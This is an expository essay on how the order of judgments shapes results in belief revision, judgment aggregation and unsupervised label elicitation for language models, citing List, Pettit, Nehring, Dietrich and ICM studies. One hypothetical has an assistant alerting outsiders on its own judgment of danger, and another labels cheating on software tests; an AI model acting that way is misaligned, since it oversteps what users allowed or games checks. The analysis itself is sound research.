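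The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Different people read the two descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show anyone reversing their own choice. Gold and List draw on gambling studies for evidence that the way a question is asked changes what people consider. In one study, people who chose one gamble but put a higher price on another spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. That shows a change in attention, which is not quite the same as a change in the order of steps. Gold and List say that the empirical condition needs more research.

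### If the newest judgment wins

It might seem that the trouble comes from being stubborn about old judgments, and that an agent willing to revise them would do better. List mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the agent keeps its disposition on the new proposition and changes earlier judgments to fit. List doesn't develop it, but a field of logic known as belief revision has studied similar rules since the 1980s. In its standard theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the agent always accepts the new sentence and removes older ones where consistency requires it. (Some logicians object that there are things a reasonable agent would never accept, whatever it heard.)

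The assistant then has to choose which earlier judgment to drop, a choice that doesn't arise under priority to the past. If it has accepted P and P → ¬R and now accepts R, it can restore consistency by dropping either P or P → ¬R. The standard theory makes the choice by ranking beliefs by how "entrenched" they are, meaning roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The theory grew partly out of work on changes to legal codes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who apply it to norms have had to modify it extensively.

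A simpler answer is to drop the oldest judgment that causes a conflict. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006) describe one such procedure, linear merging, in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*. It starts with the newest item and works backwards, keeping each older item only if it is consistent with everything kept so far. When the agent is disposed to accept every item, linear merging gives the same result as List's procedure on the reversed path.

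The two paths in the table therefore lead to opposite verdicts again, but with the verdicts swapped:

- **Starting from the user's choice:** The newest items are Q → R, Q and R, which are consistent, so the assistant keeps them. It can also keep P → ¬R, but then has to drop P. It adds the warning.
- **Starting from the injuries:** The newest items are P and P → ¬R, which rule out R. The assistant can keep Q → R, but then has to drop Q. It leaves out the warning and concludes that the warning doesn't prevent injuries.

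Priority to the present gives the same totals over all 120 orders as priority to the past, 92 with the warning and 28 without, because reversing every order gives the same 120 orders. But the assistant now always adds the warning if it considers R last, whereas under priority to the past it always does so if it considers R first.

*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) contrasts revision procedures by how firmly the agent holds a new item after accepting it. Under Boutilier's "natural revision", the item soon becomes as easy to remove as any other when something newer arrives, while under Rott's "radical revision" the agent can never give it up.

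Delgrande and colleagues argue that newer information deserves no extra weight when the facts aren't changing. They imagine someone who comes home to three phone messages from friends, each describing the same party. The order of the messages has no bearing on what happened at the party. Their argument seems just as strong against favoring the earliest message, and it carries over to moral questions, since whether an assistant should respect a user's choice doesn't depend on when the question was asked.

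List partly answers this by noting that a decision path can follow order of importance instead of order in time. The weightiest propositions then come first, and priority to the past means that weightier judgments constrain lighter ones. Importance is a much better reason than timing for letting some judgments overrule others. But to use it here, somebody would have to decide whether respecting the user's choice is weightier than preventing injuries, which is most of what the assistant was trying to work out. List accepts that when different paths give different results, the choice of path needs a justification.

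The result still depends on order if the oldest item has priority instead of the newest. Schwind and Konieczny (2020), in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, remove this dependence by adding order-independence as a separate requirement and no longer giving priority to the newest item. Whether training a language model resembles either priority rule has to be tested empirically.

### Where the model is unrealistic

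List's agent either accepts a proposition or doesn't, whereas a language model gives each answer with some probability. Suppose the assistant accepts P → ¬R with probability 0.55 and Q → R with probability 0.95. List's model treats both as accepted, so on the path that starts from the user's choice, the assistant keeps P → ¬R and gives up Q → R, even though it is much more likely to accept Q → R. List notes that dispositions could instead take any value from 0 to 1, and thinks the yes-or-no version is more plausible for normative propositions than for factual ones such as Q.

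The outcome is guaranteed to be consistent only if the agent also notices everything that its accepted propositions imply. If the assistant accepted P and P → ¬R but failed to see that they rule out R, it would follow its disposition, accept R, and contradict itself. Belief revision theory usually makes a similar assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "clearly an unrealistic idealization". The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by reading the theory as a description of what people are committed to believing, whether or not they believe it. That may be a good reading of the logic, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting what a language model will do.

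The most doubtful assumption for language models is that settling one proposition leaves the dispositions on all the others unchanged. In List's procedure, an earlier judgment can affect a later one only by implying it or its negation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found a different kind of influence in 22 open-weight models. Each conversation contained a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, followed by an answer that Armstrong had fixed in advance and presented as the model's own. Then came a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Armstrong measured how far changing the first answer shifted the second:

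κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(second answer | first answer "No")

Here ℓ is the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The first answer shifts the second in the same direction if κ is positive and in the opposite direction if κ is negative.

The two conversations in each comparison differed only in the first answer, so that answer must have caused the shift. Armstrong also found that removing a single direction from the models' internal activity, shared across topics as different as foods and social groups, left at most 17% of the effect. That doesn't look much like a check for logical conflict between two particular answers. The influence was also unstable. In one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the opening instructions reversed how its internal mechanism responded to the earlier answer.

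These shifts happened within a conversation, without any training, and many of the questions were not about values. People's moral judgments also change with the order of the scenarios they see, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* says it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in language models. But if one answer can change the disposition on another question, Theorem 1 no longer gives the exact condition for strong path dependence. Suppose a model would say yes to either of two logically unrelated questions with probability 0.6, but saying yes to one lowers its probability of saying yes to the other to 0.4. Its initial dispositions are consistent, so Theorem 1 implies that no two paths can contradict each other. However, if the model always gives its more likely answer, it accepts whichever proposition comes first and rejects the other.

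## When is the order harmless, and what does it cost to make it so?

An agent with consistent initial dispositions never reaches contradictory conclusions, whatever order it takes the questions in. A single person or model can therefore avoid the worst kind of path dependence by becoming consistent. List points out that a group has no such remedy, because the majority judgments of consistent people can be inconsistent, as the three judges' were. The same problem can arise when a developer combines any sources of judgment, such as annotators, policy documents or principles.

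Theorems about groups apply most directly to what developers do before training, when they combine many judgments into one set of labels or principles. Suppose a developer settles the questions one at a time by vote and keeps each new answer consistent with the earlier ones. The group then behaves like List's single agent, with its majority judgments as its initial dispositions.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

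List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, asked whether any other voting rule could avoid the contradictions that majority voting can produce. They wanted the rule to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of judgments, as long as each source's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** The result stays the same if the sources swap judgments with each other, so no source has special weight.
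- **Systematicity:** The result on a proposition depends only on which sources accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no such rule always gives complete, consistent and closed results if the agenda contains two separate propositions and their conjunction.

The court case is nearly enough to prove it. "Contract", "breach" and "not both" each have two supporters out of three, so anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat them alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both, which is also a contradiction. For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge finds both a contract and a breach and the other finds neither, which keeps the three counts equal. An even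 number of judges can split equally on whether there were both a contract and a breach, and the rule must then accept both answers or neither.

Taking the propositions in sequence removes the contradiction, but the result may then depend on the sequence. List proved that no anonymous rule can guarantee results that are both complete and independent of the order. On some path, any given proposition comes first, and then only the votes on that proposition count. If the order never mattered, the result on every proposition would have to match the votes on it alone, and List and Pettit had already shown that such results can't always be complete and consistent. (List's theorem assumes, like theirs, a single voting rule for every proposition.)

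If the majority's judgments happen to be consistent, every order leads to the same result. The theorem shows only that this can't be guaranteed for every group.

### Agendas on which the order never matters

For some agendas, the order of voting doesn't affect the result, whatever the sources' judgments are. According to *Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013), if no votes are tied, sequential majority voting is path-independent exactly when every minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has two members.

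Any two majorities share at least one source, and no consistent source accepts two incompatible propositions, so two incompatible propositions can't both have a majority. When all conflicts are between pairs, the majority's judgments are therefore always consistent, and the procedure never has to overrule one. But three propositions that are only jointly incompatible can all have majorities. If each of three sources rejects a different one, every proposition gets two votes out of three.

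Questions about where to draw a line on a single scale pass the test. Suppose the agenda asks whether an assistant should warn users about injury risks of one in a hundred, one in a thousand, and one in ten thousand. Anyone who would warn about a smaller risk would presumably warn about a larger one, so every conflict involves just two answers. Majority voting then picks the median position. *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2011) gives an example in which 20% of a population want no inheritance tax, 35% want a rate of 10%, and 45% want a rate of 50%. A majority wants some tax and a majority opposes anything above 10%, so the result is 10% whatever the order of the questions.

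Few agendas that connect principles to verdicts will pass. The poem agenda fails because its conflict involves three judgments. Any agenda with two propositions and their conjunction also fails, as does a ranking of three or more options.

### Overruling a judgment that everyone shares

Path dependence can overturn a judgment on which all the sources agree, which makes it harder to tolerate than if it only affected questions on which they disagree. In an example List adapted from Pettit, each of a government's three members wants to spend more on two of education, health care and defence, and each leaves out a different one. None of them wants to raise taxes, but they all agree that increasing spending in all three areas would require a tax rise.

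If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise. It then approves more money for education and health care, and has to refuse the increase for defence even though two members want it. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three spending increases and must raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

Moral principles can combine in the same way. Suppose three sources help decide what an assistant should do when it believes a user is in danger. All three agree that the assistant should alert someone if these principles hold: preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a confidence, the assistant should trust its own judgment of danger, and it may contact people outside the conversation.

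| | Harm outweighs confidentiality | Trust its own judgment | May contact outsiders | Should alert someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Source 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Source 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer who settles the principles first will conclude that the assistant should alert someone, even though no source accepts that conclusion. Each source relied on a different safeguard, and the three votes removed all of them. If the four questions come in a random order, this happens a quarter of the time, because the answer to whichever question comes last has to fit the earlier answers.

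Nehring and colleagues prove that sequential majority voting never overrules a unanimous judgment, in any order, exactly when no minimal inconsistent set of judgments has more than three members. If two earlier majority judgments together rule out a later one, at least one source belongs to both majorities. That source is consistent, so it must reject the later judgment, which therefore wasn't unanimous. With three earlier judgments, there may be no source that accepts them all, so the judgment they rule out can be unanimous.

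By this test, a unanimous judgment can be overruled on the table-saw agenda but not on the poem agenda. The table-saw agenda's two arguments, one from the user's choice and one from preventing injuries, together form a minimal inconsistent set of four propositions.

Rankings are vulnerable too once there are four options. Nehring and colleagues use a standard example from voting theory, which we can read as three annotators ranking responses A, B, C and D from best to worst:

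- **Annotator 1:** A, B, C, D
- **Annotator 2:** B, C, D, A
- **Annotator 3:** C, D, A, B

All three annotators put C above D. But suppose the developer first compares D with A, then A with B, then B with C. D beats A by two votes to one, A beats B, and B beats C. The ranking must then be D, A, B, C, which puts D above C even though the developer never compared the two. A reward model trained on this ranking would learn to score D highest, although every annotator thought C was better.

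### Which results can some order reach?

Nehring and colleagues define the Condorcet set, which contains a complete and consistent set of judgments if no other such set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. They prove that the Condorcet set contains exactly the results that sequential majority voting can reach in some order.

We can reach any member of the set by starting with the questions on which it agrees with the majority. Those judgments are consistent, so the procedure accepts them all. They also settle the remaining questions, since otherwise the member could have agreed with the majority on one more. Conversely, sequential voting departs from the majority only when the judgments already accepted force it to, so no consistent set can keep all the majority judgments in its outcome and add another.

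In the court case, the Condorcet set consists of the three judges' views. Peleg and Zamir (2017), in *Sequential aggregation of judgments*, work through the orders in which the court could decide the issues. Deciding both premises before liability gives the same result as the premise-based procedure. If the court considers the contract and liability before the breach, it finds that there was a valid contract but no breach. If it considers the breach and liability before the contract, it finds that there was a breach but no valid contract. In the last two cases the court's verdict determines one of its findings, which is hard to defend as legal reasoning, although every step follows from a majority vote or from logic.

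For the four responses, the set has five members. Six comparisons can come in 720 orders, and these are the results:

| Final ranking, best first | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| B, C, D, A | 348 |
| A, B, C, D | 116 |
| C, D, A, B | 116 |
| C, A, B, D | 96 |
| D, A, B, C | 44 |

Only about 6% of orders produce a ranking that contradicts the unanimous judgment that C is better than D. But depending on the order, any response can come first, and in each of the six comparisons either response can rank higher.

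Order doesn't always have such wide effects. Nehring and colleagues prove that the order can change the answer to a question exactly when the question belongs to a minimal inconsistent set whose members all have majority support. A developer could use this result to find the questions at risk without trying different orders. If the majority labels on a connected agenda are consistent, no question is at risk. If they are inconsistent, the Condorcet set has at least three members, because the conflict involves at least three judgments and a suitable order can overturn any one of them.

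### Choosing the order and voting strategically

Somebody may choose the order, or it may just reflect when questions came up. Nehring and colleagues note that the size of the Condorcet set measures the power of whoever sets the order in the first case, and the role of historical accident in the second. In List's example, a minister could use the order to influence the outcome without changing anyone's mind. One who cares most about defence would put taxes last, while one who opposes the defence increase would put it after taxes and the other two items.

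A developer might have this power without intending to use it. Taking principles in the order they appear in a document is also a choice of order, and people voting on each principle may not notice that their earlier votes have already settled the answer to a later one.

Even when the order is fixed, people can influence the result by voting dishonestly. Suppose the government always votes on taxes, education, health care and defence in that order. The third member wants more money for both health care and defence but cares most about defence. If she votes against the increase for health care, it fails, and the government can then approve the increase for defence without raising taxes. Peleg and Zamir give a similar example from the court. Judge 3 thinks there was no contract, so the defendant isn't liable. Judge 3 can get that verdict by pretending to think there was also no breach, even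 if the court always votes on the premises first.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, show that this problem and path dependence nearly always occur together. They study quota rules, which accept a proposition if at least a certain number of sources accept it. Majority voting is one such rule, but the number can be higher or lower and can differ between propositions. A sequential quota rule combines such quotas with priority to the past. Under mild conditions, its result is independent of the order if and only if no source can ever gain by misreporting a judgment. For majority voting with an odd number of sources, the test for both properties is the same as before, that no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members.

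Strategic voting is probably a small worry with ordinary annotators, who rarely know what the others said or care which label wins. It would matter more if a developer invited organizations with something at stake to vote on a model's principles.

### Leaving questions open

One way to avoid contradictory results is to require more than a simple majority and make no judgment where the sources fall short. If n is the number of sources and z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set, Dietrich and List prove that a uniform quota m always gives consistent results exactly when

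m > n − n/z.

With 100 annotators, the quota must be at least 67 if z is 3, 76 if z is 4, and 91 if z is 10. If z propositions each meet the quota, fewer than n/z annotators reject each one. There are then fewer than n rejections in total, so at least one annotator accepts all z propositions. That annotator's judgments are consistent, so the z propositions are consistent with each other. List's earlier version requires support from more than (k − 1)/k of the annotators, where k is the number of separate questions on the agenda. This is often stricter than necessary, because a long agenda may contain only conflicts that each involve a few propositions.

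A quota above this threshold rules out contradictory conclusions, but the order can still decide whether the group reaches a conclusion. Suppose the quota is 67, and 70 annotators find a reply honest, 70 find it kind, and 40 find it both. If the developer asks about honesty and kindness first, the group accepts both, which implies that the reply is honest and kind. If the developer first asks whether the reply is both, neither yes nor no gets 67 votes, and the group leaves that question open. When z is 3 or more, unanimity is the only uniform quota that removes this weaker dependence, and it gives every source a veto.

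The drawback is that the questions that divide people go unanswered. That may be acceptable for a committee, but a language model still has to respond when a user asks. If a developer leaves a question out of the training data, the model's answer will depend on its earlier training and on whatever it generalizes from other examples. The developer could train the model to say that the question is unsettled, but that is also a position, and some sources may reject it.

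Different quotas for different propositions sometimes give complete results that don't depend on the order. For an agenda with the same form as the poem agenda, Dietrich and List find exactly one set of quotas that does this. The rule accepts H, the ban on falsehood, only if every source does. It accepts either N, the ban on praising the bad poem, or H → N if at least one source accepts that proposition.

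In the poem example, the three annotators' majority labels contradicted each other. Under this rule, H is rejected because two acceptances aren't enough, and N is accepted because one is enough. The result is that an assistant may sometimes say something false but must not flatter the beginner. This is consistent, but none of the annotators held that combination of views. Dietrich and List call the rule "questionable", which seems too mild. If the agenda has "if and only if" in place of "if", no set of quotas works.

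### Relying on one source

If one source decides everything, the group's judgments are as consistent as that source's, and the order no longer matters, but nobody else's judgment counts. For a model, the deciding source could be one trusted expert or one carefully written document. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which the chosen person steps in only when the group's judgments conflict, and others can appeal. This keeps most of the group's influence, but one person still decides the hard cases.

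The deciding source also has to be consistent. Keswani and colleagues found that people who judged the same kidney-allocation cases repeatedly didn't always give the same answers, and a written document can contain principles that conflict in cases its writers didn't foresee. If the source has inconsistent dispositions, the outcome again depends on the path, as it does with a single agent.

### Relying on sources that line up

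Majority voting is safe if we can arrange the sources in a row so that, for every proposition, those that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. The dividing point can be different for each proposition. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) calls this condition unidimensional alignment.

List illustrates this with a five-member version of the government. At one end, two members want all three spending increases and the tax rise to pay for them. The next wants more for education and health care, the next for education only, and the last wants no increases. Majorities approve education and health care and reject defence and taxes, which is what the middle member wants. When an odd number of sources are lined up this way, the majority always agrees with the middle one, whose judgments are consistent, so the majority's are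 too.

So if the number of sources is odd and none of them agrees with the majority on every question, a developer can quickly tell that they don't line up. The sources in the danger example fail this check, since each rejects a principle that the majority accepts.

A developer can't simply decide that the sources will line up. List distinguishes forbidding people to express views that break the pattern from finding that such views don't occur in practice. Forbidding them defeats much of the purpose of asking. List and Pettit mention that discussion might bring people closer together, but they cite doubts about whether it does. Annotators who range from cautious to permissive might line up on questions about warnings, but they seem less likely to do so on an agenda that also covers honesty and privacy, because someone who is cautious about injuries may be relaxed about white lies.

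Alignment is sufficient but not necessary for the order to be harmless. For a particular set of labels, it is enough that the majority's judgments are consistent, which a developer can check directly. But alignment would also explain the consistency and give some reason to expect it on new questions.

### Fixing the order in advance

The remaining option is to accept that the order matters and choose it for a good reason. List and Pettit describe a general version of the premise-based procedure, in which the group chooses which propositions to treat as basic. If the basic propositions are logically independent, the order of voting among them makes no difference. The judgments on them may still leave some other questions open.

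Peleg and Zamir argue that every such problem has a natural order, as in the court case, where the contract and the breach come before liability. In *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, Dietrich (2015) uses a less rigid structure. The group states which propositions are premises for which others, without putting them all in a single order, and each decision has to respect earlier decisions. A developer could say that the principles about confidentiality and outside contact both bear on whether to alert someone, without saying which matters more. Dietrich gives conditions under which such rules produce consistent results, but proves that loosening systematicity in this way doesn't generally remove the impossibility results.

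A natural order is easiest to defend when some questions are factual. In an example from Dietrich and List, a government must judge by majority vote whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether action is right if and only if the weapons exist. If the government starts with the weapons and the principle, it concludes that there are no weapons and so doesn't act. If it starts with the action and the principle, it decides to act and then infers that the weapons exist. Few people would defend the second order. There is often no such asymmetry among moral principles, and List and Pettit accept that a group may not agree on which propositions should come first.

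A well-chosen order can protect unanimous preferences in rankings, though it may not protect unanimous judgments of other kinds. Nehring and colleagues prove that a developer can avoid overruling a unanimous preference by comparing one response with all the others, then a second response with all those remaining, and so on. In the four-response example, starting with A gives the ranking C, D, A, B, and starting with B gives A, B, C, D. The first response still influences the result, but C always stays above D.

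No order gives the same protection when a verdict depends on three or more principles, as in the danger example. Putting the verdict first would have prevented the alert that everyone rejected, but it can fail with other sources. Suppose all three sources accept that the assistant may contact outsiders. The first rejects the confidentiality principle and the second rejects the principle about the assistant trusting its own judgment, so both reject the alert. The third accepts everything, including the alert. If the developer starts with the verdict and leaves outside contact until last, the sources reject the alert by two to one, then accept the confidentiality and judgment principles by the same margin. The developer must then conclude that the assistant may not contact outsiders, although all three sources accept that it may.

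## What happens when all the judgments are made consistent at once?

We can settle all the questions at once by listing every complete and consistent set of judgments, comparing each set with all the inputs together, and choosing the closest. Nobody then has to justify an order for the questions, but somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness and what to do about ties.

### The closest consistent set

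The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions on which two sets of judgments differ. The rule adds up each candidate's distances from all the sources and picks the candidate with the smallest total. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, calls this the median rule. In the court case, four sets of judgments are consistent with the law:

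| Contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Distance from Judge 1 | Distance from Judge 2 | Distance from Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No | No | No | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The median rule eliminates only the last set, and the other three tie. These three are the judges' own views. They also make up the Condorcet set, which contains the results that sequential majority voting can reach in some order. According to Slavkovik, the median rule always chooses from within that set, so it can exclude some of those results but can't add new ones, and in this case it excludes none.

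Ties are less likely when the majorities differ in size. In *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014) give an example in which seven people vote on three propositions that can't all be true. The first two propositions get five votes each and the third gets four. Rejecting the third leaves eight disagreements with the voters, while rejecting either of the others leaves ten, so minimizing disagreement means rejecting the proposition with the smallest majority.

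This rule avoids List and Pettit's impossibility theorem by giving up systematicity, the condition that the result on a proposition depends only on who accepts it. Everaere and colleagues think this condition should be dropped. Suppose the four people who accept the third proposition also accept a fourth that is logically unrelated to the rest. The rule accepts the fourth and rejects the third, although the votes are identical, because only the third conflicts with anything better supported. That seems reasonable. But Everaere and colleagues also point out that when four people vote for a proposition and four against, any definite answer needs information beyond the votes.

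### Weights and the choice of agenda

The court could break its tie by giving some questions more weight. Suppose a disagreement about liability counts w times as much as a disagreement about a premise. The total for finding the defendant liable is then 2 + 2w, and the total for each of the two sets that reject one premise is 3 + w. The defendant is liable if w is below 1 and not liable if w is above 1. The court still has to choose between following the premises and following the verdict, but it now does so by choosing w.

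A less arbitrary way to set weights is to use the logical connections between the judgments. Slavkovik describes a rule, due to Dietrich, that weights each judgment by how many answers the judge would have to change to give it up and stay consistent. Judge 1 would have to change two answers to give up any one of them. Judge 2 could deny the contract without changing anything else, so that finding has a weight of only 1. Each candidate set's score is the total weight of the judges' judgments that it shares. The two sets that reject one premise score 9 each, while the liable set and the set that rejects both premises score 8 each. The court therefore finds the defendant not liable, but the tie leaves open whether the contract or the breach was missing.

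Counting judgments also makes the result depend on how the agenda is written. The assistant in the table-saw example accepted five propositions that can't all be true. It can become consistent with one change, by giving up either P (respect the user's choice) or P → ¬R (respecting that choice rules out the warning), and it then includes the warning. Leaving the warning out takes two changes. So the closest consistent set always includes the warning, whereas 23% of the orders led to no warning.

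If the agenda also contains a paraphrase of P that the assistant also accepts, giving up P takes two changes, so the assistant gives up P → ¬R instead. If the agenda contains three wordings of P and three of P → ¬R, adding the warning takes three changes and leaving it out still takes two, so the verdict reverses even though nothing about table saws or users has changed.

Rules that consider all the judgments together can also disagree. Slavkovik's ranked agenda rule is essentially List's procedure with the judgments taken in order of how many votes they received. In one of her examples, with 17 sources and five propositions, this rule and the median rule give opposite answers on three of the five. The median rule's choice agrees with the sources 49 times, and the ranked agenda rule's choice agrees 48 times. Removing one proposition that overlaps with another would put the ranked agenda rule's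 choice ahead, 41 to 39.

### Labels that predict one another

The median rule needs judgments to start from. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which starts from questions without answers. ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, one trained only on general text. The developer can then train a model on those labels without asking people for any.

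The method gives every labelled set D a score:

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its label. To find each probability, Wen and colleagues put the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and measure how likely the model is to answer yᵢ. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which they call mutual predictability. I(D) is the number of contradictory pairs of labels, and α is the weight given to predictability relative to contradictions.

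Their illustration uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Logic requires only that each claim and its reverse get different labels, which leaves four possible labellings. The one that favors both honesty and correct code scores highest because it matches what the model has already learned about harmlessness.

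Without the second term, the search could get a high score by giving everything the same label, since identical labels are easy to predict. The researchers therefore add simple constraints. Two different answers to a factual question can't both be true, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A. When the constraints were removed, the search almost always gave everything the same label on a task about which response is more helpful and harmless. On a test of common misconceptions, removing them made results only moderately worse.

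These constraints all apply to pairs of judgments, so they would miss the contradiction in the poem judgments, any two of which are compatible, and would allow a circular preference among three responses. Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability also enforces subtler kinds of consistency. It may, because a model given two premises labelled true should often predict that their conclusion is true. But that depends on the model detecting the implication, and Wen and colleagues didn't use constraints on three or more judgments in their experiments.

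### How the search works

A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the method can't compare them all. It builds up a set step by step:

1. It labels eight examples at random and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It draws another example, which may be new or already labelled. New examples with a logical connection to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. It gives the example whichever label the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
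4. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries every consistent way of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. If the total score has risen, it keeps the change. If the score has fallen, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

It then returns to step 2. The fourth step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is too weak. With α at its usual starting value of 50, raising the probability of one label by a few percent can outweigh a contradiction. Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions remained when they relied on the score alone.

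The last step borrows from simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck on one that small changes can't improve. At the start, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept. After 10,000 iterations, the chance is below 1%.

The order of labeling matters here even though the score doesn't depend on it. The eight random labels influence the ninth, the ninth influences the tenth, and the questions that come up early are chosen by chance. Unlike List's procedure, the search can return to an early label and change it. When a new label contradicts an old one, neither has priority, and the search keeps whichever pair of labels fits better with everything else. Even if a new label conflicts with many old ones, the method tries changing the old ones before it decides whether to reject the new one.

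### Good and bad starting points

Wen and colleagues tested how much the starting labels matter. They ran the method on the misconceptions test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, starting with correct, random, or entirely wrong labels. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

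This is good evidence that the search can recover from a bad start, but accuracy isn't a direct measure of path dependence. Two runs that each label 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly can still disagree on as many as 40% of them. The questions also had correct answers, and the model already contained some information about them, which would make different runs more likely to produce the same labels. This effect may be much weaker on a moral question where the model's associations support both answers.

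The number of starting labels made a bigger difference. In preliminary tests, when the researchers labelled every example at the start, either at random or with the model's own first answers, the search often got stuck with poor labels. With no starting labels, the model failed to identify the task and did little better than chance. The researchers used eight starting labels as a compromise between these two problems.

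A developer who wants to repair an existing model's judgments may face the same problem. The model already has a disposition on every question, and using those dispositions as the starting labels resembles the setup in which the search got stuck. If thousands of labels support each other, changing any one of them can lower the score even when changing many together would raise it. Revision helps only if the search can get from the current set of labels to the better one.

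### When does the starting point stop mattering?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of methods like this one. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability according to the model. To calculate it, we take the probability of the first answer, multiply by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The order of the answers makes no difference to the result if

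P(a₁) · P(a₂ | a₁) = P(a₂) · P(a₁ | a₂)

for any two answers a₁ and a₂. This equation, which they call the chain rule, always holds for an agent that updates its beliefs by the laws of probability. For a language model that reads earlier answers in its prompt, or trains on them, it holds only approximately. Qiu and colleagues say that nobody has established how large the error can be, though they expect it to be less serious when different kinds of examples are well mixed. ICM's score avoids multiplying along a sequence, since it predicts each label from all the others, but the prompt still has to list those others in some order.

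Qiu and colleagues study Gibbs sampling, a search that repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer to it from the model's probabilities, given all the other current answers. They prove that if the search can get from any set of answers to any other, its starting point has no influence in the long run. The search spends more of its time on more coherent sets.

Reaching the long-run result can take a very long time. The paper's example is about which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both, and 0.165 to each of the four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. The four combinations with mayonnaise on only one of them have a probability of 0.01 each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise when the model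 is asked only about the burger.

A search that starts with mustard and ketchup can reach the best pair only through one of the unlikely combinations. Each time it redraws the burger's sauce, it has about a 3% chance of switching to mayonnaise, so it should reach the best pair before long, but it will spend only about 30% of its time there. If we raise all the probabilities to the tenth power and rescale them, the search spends about 99% of its time on the best pair in the long run. But the chance of switching to mayonnaise on a given redraw falls to about three in ten trillion, so in practice the search stays where it started. The settings that most concentrate the long-run result on one answer can therefore also make the actual result depend most on the starting point. Qiu and colleagues note this trade-off in general terms, and recommend moderate settings and stopping early.

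They also prove a worst-case lower bound on accuracy, which is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They say this doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in typical cases. The guarantee also assumes that there is a correct set of answers and that the model's pretraining favors it, which limits how well it applies to contested value judgments.

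### The model's associations decide

If a search finds the most coherent set of judgments, it changes those that fit badly with the model's associations, so a developer who wants different judgments won't get them. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. They used ICM to label which of two poems was better, without mentioning the preference, and it did no better than guessing. They deliberately chose a preference that no method could have inferred. But a developer's intended values may also include things that pretraining doesn't make prominent, and the coherence of the labels doesn't show that they are missing.

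Even telling the model which concept to use may not be enough. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used public statements that differed in both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, the labels from almost every method they tried still matched political leaning better than correctness. They tested a method related to ICM, but not ICM itself. The related method needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. Its labels also matched political leaning better. It did better than the other methods on a second dataset, where the task was to identify sexually explicit comments and the competing feature was toxicity.

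One of the methods they tested, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's internal activity for both. Without changing the model, it then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a score. Training reduces a consistency loss, which is low when the two versions get opposite and confident scores. This loss enforces only the weak requirement not to accept both a proposition and its negation, and any feature that clearly separates the two versions can satisfy it. The feature that stands out most therefore determines what the probe treats as "true". Wen and colleagues found that this method chose the more helpful and harmless response only 53% of the time, compared with 68% for ICM.

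Canavan and colleagues also tested methods on a mix of solutions to mathematics problems and political claims about what ought to happen. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the politics. Every method that didn't use correct labels for these tasks was about equally confident about both. A developer who relied on the labels these methods produce could turn an open moral question into a firm judgment, because the methods produce an answer for everything.

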